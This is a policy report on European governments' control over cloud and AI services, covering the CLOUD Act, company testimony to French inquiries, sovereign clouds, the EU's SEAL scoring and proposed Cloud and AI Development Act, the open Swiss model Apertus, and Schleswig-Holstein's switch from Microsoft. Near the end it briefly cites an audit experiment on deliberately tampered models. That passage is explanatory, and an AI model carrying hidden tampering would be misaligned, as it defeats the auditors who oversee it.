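The CLOUD Act, the American law that worried British MPs, covers data that companies under US jurisdiction control, even when it is stored abroad. A ministry therefore gains no legal protection by choosing a Microsoft data centre in Paris over one in Virginia. The Act governs access to data and does not let the US government switch off a service. That power comes from other laws, such as those behind the sanctions on Khan, so a state may be well protected against losing a service but exposed to having its data read, or the reverse.

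Two Microsoft France managers, Anton Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, conceded to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025 that the company could not refuse a valid American order for data held in France. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," they said, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. The inquiry later concluded that the French state had not done enough to protect public data from large technology companies.

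A French National Assembly inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath in May 2026. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, said that American authorities need a judge's approval and evidence of a serious crime to obtain the content of a customer's files (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said Microsoft contests such demands in court and has never given a foreign authority data from a French public body. She said she knew of one case in three years that involved a private company.

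The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to hand over data once they lost every appeal. De Bilbao offered to answer in writing, and Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. Google's representative said the company obeys judges in every country where it operates.

This testimony suggests that demands for European governments' data under the CLOUD Act are rare. It is weaker evidence about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American intelligence agencies secretly obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. Google's representative said that American law prevented the company from discussing such requests, and that its public reports give only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Amazon said that its reports include secret requests, and that it has never given the US government data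 belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted that a company could publish an exact count of requests it must keep secret.

The companies have a stronger technical argument, which is that if a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for an archive, but a language model must process a question in readable form to answer it. "Confidential computing" reduces the exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the chip, which the cloud company's staff cannot open. The ministry must then trust whoever designed that protection, usually another American company.

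### What a "sovereign" cloud supplies

Companies sell products as "sovereign cloud" that offer different kinds of control. A customer may control where its data is stored, whose law applies, who operates the service, or who can inspect and change the software.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres, European staff run it, and Amazon says it would keep working even if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world. That would help in a crisis, but Amazon still owns it. Two French services give the American provider less control. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on machines disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud, and Microsoft owns no part of it. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat on its board but no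 vote.

In December 2025 S3NS earned SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for clouds that hold sensitive data. Google's own cloud cannot qualify because its owner is American. A working S3NS service took five years to produce, and the qualification covers about 30 services but no ready-made office software.

The table shows how much control a state gets from each arrangement when it uses AI.

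| Arrangement | Data in Europe | Protection from American law | Operator | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on an ordinary American cloud | If the customer chooses it | No | American company | Inputs and outputs only |
| Closed model on Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Yes | Limited, because Amazon owns it | European staff of an American company | Inputs and outputs only |
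| Closed American model on a French-controlled cloud | Yes | For the operator, but not for the model's developer | French company | Inputs and outputs only |
| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Yes | Yes, for data and operation | The state | Weights, but perhaps not training data |
| Fully open model on the state's own machines | Yes | Yes, for data and operation | The state | Weights, training data and code |

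If S3NS hosted a closed American model for a French ministry, the data would stay in France, French staff would run the service, and an American court would find it much harder to obtain the ministry's files. Yet the ministry could not examine the training data or repair a fault in the model. The developer could also refuse to supply the next version, perhaps because the US government had ordered it to, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The installed copy might keep working if the licence allowed it, but it would become outdated. The underlying cloud software also depends on updates, and a disconnected cloud that stops receiving security fixes from Google or Microsoft becomes riskier to use every month.

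Microsoft gives the French cybersecurity agency secure, read-only access to selected source code. This could help the agency's specialists find a deliberate weakness in Microsoft's software, but they could not remove it themselves.

### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, turned these distinctions into a scoring system for its own cloud contract. In April 2026 it chose four suppliers to provide EU institutions with up to €180 million of cloud services over six years. The Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes a scale from SEAL-0, for no sovereignty, to SEAL-4, which requires a fully European supply chain from chips to software. Bidders needed at least SEAL-2, which means they comply with EU law without the customer having to add protections for the data.

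No winner reached SEAL-4. Three reached SEAL-3: STACKIT from Germany, Scaleway from France, and a partnership between Luxembourg's Post Telecom and the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud. A group led by the Belgian company Proximus reached only SEAL-2 with S3NS because its service runs on Google's technology.

The Commission overstates the protection SEAL-3 offers when it says that suppliers at this level are immune to supply disruption by companies outside the EU. If only SEAL-4 requires European chips, a SEAL-3 supplier may still depend on chips from elsewhere. It could keep its existing machines running during an embargo, but it would struggle to replace them or add more. This is a serious limit for AI, which needs large numbers of advanced chips.

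The Commission also gave each bidder an overall score based on 48 criteria, which its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) groups into eight categories, from legal exposure to environmental sustainability. Combining such different qualities in one score can hide a weakness. Efficient cooling, for example, could raise the score of a bidder exposed to foreign law. The minimum SEAL level prevents the most serious cases. The system's main strength is that it makes suppliers' claims comparable. Before it existed, any company could call its cloud sovereign, and purchasing officers had no agreed way to challenge the claim.

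### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would apply similar tests to public bodies throughout the EU. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the market. The law was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and most of its duties would start a year after it entered into force.

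It would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services, which European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) defines:

- **Level 1:** The supplier has a legal base in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there, unless the customer asks otherwise. An American company's European subsidiary could qualify.
- **Level 2:** An auditor checks the service. A foreign-controlled supplier must show that it has prevented foreign access to data, foreign disruption, and the enforcement of foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.
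- **Level 3:** Foreign-controlled suppliers are excluded unless the Commission has approved their home country. Staff must be EU citizens.
- **Level 4:** There is no exception for approved countries, and no foreign company may control how the software develops.

The sanctions test at level 2 addresses what happened to Khan. Given what Microsoft France told the Senate, a wholly owned American subsidiary probably could not pass it honestly, but a separately owned operator such as Bleu might. Irion (2026) warns in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that level 2 would still leave room for "sovereign" arrangements with the large American companies, and estimates that about 70 per cent of public-sector activities would need only level 1.

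The proposal would supplement the EU's general procurement directives. Each government would have to assess which activities matter to public order, such as defence, policing and justice, and buy only services at levels 2 to 4 for those activities. If an assessment required a change of supplier, the public body would have up to 12 months to switch. That deadline looks optimistic, given that England's NHS has allowed itself until 2029 to leave Palantir's data platform and the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its networks five months after giving the order.

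Exceptions apply where no suitable service exists, where a recent tender attracted no suitable bids, or where compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The last exception could reward lock-in, because a ministry that has built everything around one American cloud faces the highest cost of leaving and so would have the best case for staying. Governments could limit this by counting only the price of the new service and excluding the cost of switching to it.

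The proposal covers AI models less than its name suggests. When buyers choose innovative AI systems, they would have to consider a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry, but this criterion could not decide the contract. The assurance levels cover software but not hardware. Their definition of software comes from an EU cybersecurity law that refers to "computer code", and a lawyer could argue that a model's weights are data instead. Level 4 would appear to rule out closed American models if weights count as software, but a level 4 cloud could run one if they don't. Lawmakers could resolve this ambiguity with one sentence. No level requires a supplier to show the customer a model's weights or training data.

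The article on open source has "open source first" in its title but only calls for governments to encourage its use. Irion recommends a firm rule. American technology companies, by contrast, object that the proposal goes too far. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of their trade association, the CCIA, whose members include Google. The criteria for Levels 3 and 4 do cover who controls a company as well as how it behaves. But so did the first draft of the GSA's AI clause, which would have limited US federal agencies to American systems. A company's good behaviour also cannot exempt it from its own government's orders. The CCIA's complaint is stronger for ordinary services that a public body could lose for a week without harm.

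Euronews reported in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) that members of the European Parliament want the law both to give Europe control over essential technology and to help its companies compete globally. These aims can conflict. A ministry that must buy from a weaker supplier helps that supplier grow, but its staff and the public use the weaker service in the meantime.

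### Apertus, a fully open public model

A European company can run an AI service using a model that someone else controls. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has tried to keep both the service and the model under domestic control. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a model available in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

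Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. They used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had told AI companies' web crawlers to stay away. If a site had opted out by January 2025, they also removed its pages from older copies of the web. To stop the model memorising its sources, they used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage completely. In their tests, the model did not reproduce passages word for word, even when they had appeared 128 times in the training data.

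The training ran on up to 4,096 chips. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which for the larger model gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, the full set would need a little over six weeks. The real run would have taken longer if the team used fewer chips at any point. El Capitan, the American government's largest machine, could in theory do the same work in about four days. A small, rich country can therefore train one such model, but keeping up with the industry would be much harder. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of roughly 290 times as many chips.

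Outsiders can check far more about Apertus than about any closed model. The team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, copies of the model saved during training, and the charter that guides the model's answers on controversial subjects. These materials allow checks that DBT could not make on Claude. A researcher can search the training data for questions from a published test to see whether a high score reflects memorization. A newspaper that refused to let its articles be used for training can check whether the team left them out. If the finished model shows a bias, an auditor can look through the saved copies to find when it appeared and what the model was learning at the time.

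Even so, a person reading day and night would need tens of thousands of years to get through 15 trillion tokens. Auditors must therefore search for something in particular, and they can miss what they did not think to look for. Even with full access to the weights, they do not get a plain-language explanation of why the model gave one answer rather than another.

Apertus is well behind the leading closed models in capability. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare it with other open models, and report that it was the strongest fully open model in many languages and beat some open-weight models of similar size. That is a much easier comparison than one that includes the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Apertus also works only with text, so an office that receives scanned forms needs another tool to read them. The team warns that Apertus may invent facts or produce toxic text, and that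 anyone who deploys it should first test and adjust it extensively for the intended use.

Showing that governments use an open model is harder than showing that the model is open. When Apertus launched, Swisscom, the majority state-owned Swiss telecoms company, offered it to business customers. This made the model available from a Swiss host under Swiss law, but it is not evidence that any ministry relies on it.

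### Leaving Microsoft in Schleswig-Holstein

The north German state of Schleswig-Holstein has more experience replacing American software, though with office programs rather than AI. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source alternatives. By the end of the year it had replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice at almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration. Its digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on one-off costs.

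On those figures, the savings would cover the one-off spending in about seven months. But a comparison of licence fees and project costs leaves out the hours officials spend learning new programs and fixing documents whose layout has changed. Staff complained about disruption to their email during the switch. Most of the remaining workplaces were hard to switch because they used specialist programs that worked only with Word or Excel. An AI system that many other programs rely on would be hard to replace for the same reason.

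Staying with an existing provider has costs too. Chatelain told the National Assembly hearing that the head of IT at a large organisation had reported a 20 per cent price increase between two Microsoft contracts for the same services, and that Microsoft had asked the organisation not to mention it. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft publishes its prices and that increases reflect better products, higher costs and exchange rates. A customer with a working alternative can more easily challenge such an increase, even if it never switches.

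### When an open model is worth the trouble

American cloud providers have also protected states from losing control of their data. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon helped the Ukrainian government move more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 public authorities out of data centres that Russian missiles could hit. Microsoft moved Ukrainian data and services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. If Ukraine had insisted on keeping all its servers at home, it might have lost its records. Each state has to judge whether it is more likely to lose data at home or through dependence on a foreign provider, and for Ukraine the danger at home was greater.

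Capability matters as well. Newer closed models helped to raise GOV.UK Chat's accuracy by 14 percentage points. If a service answered a million questions a year, a model without that gain would give 140,000 more wrong answers. Open training data would do little to help the people who received them. On narrow tasks, however, a small open model that staff have carefully adapted may do just as well as a closed one. A department has to test both on its own questions to find out.

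Openness helps auditors look for deliberate tampering, as the experiment by Marks and colleagues showed, but only if someone carries out the audit. A state that runs Apertus also takes over the maintenance that a provider does for a closed model, and needs enough specialists to continue it after the original research grant ends. The publisher of a faulty open model cannot repair every copy, because each organisation that downloaded it must install the correction itself.

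A basic reserve model needs little hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version of Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s, though a busy service would need more. A ministry could use a closed model for everyday work and keep an open one ready for essential tasks, such as translating emergency messages or searching court files. The reserve would give worse answers, but no foreign company or government could switch it off. Staff would have to run real work through it regularly, because a model untested since installation may fail when the main service disappears.
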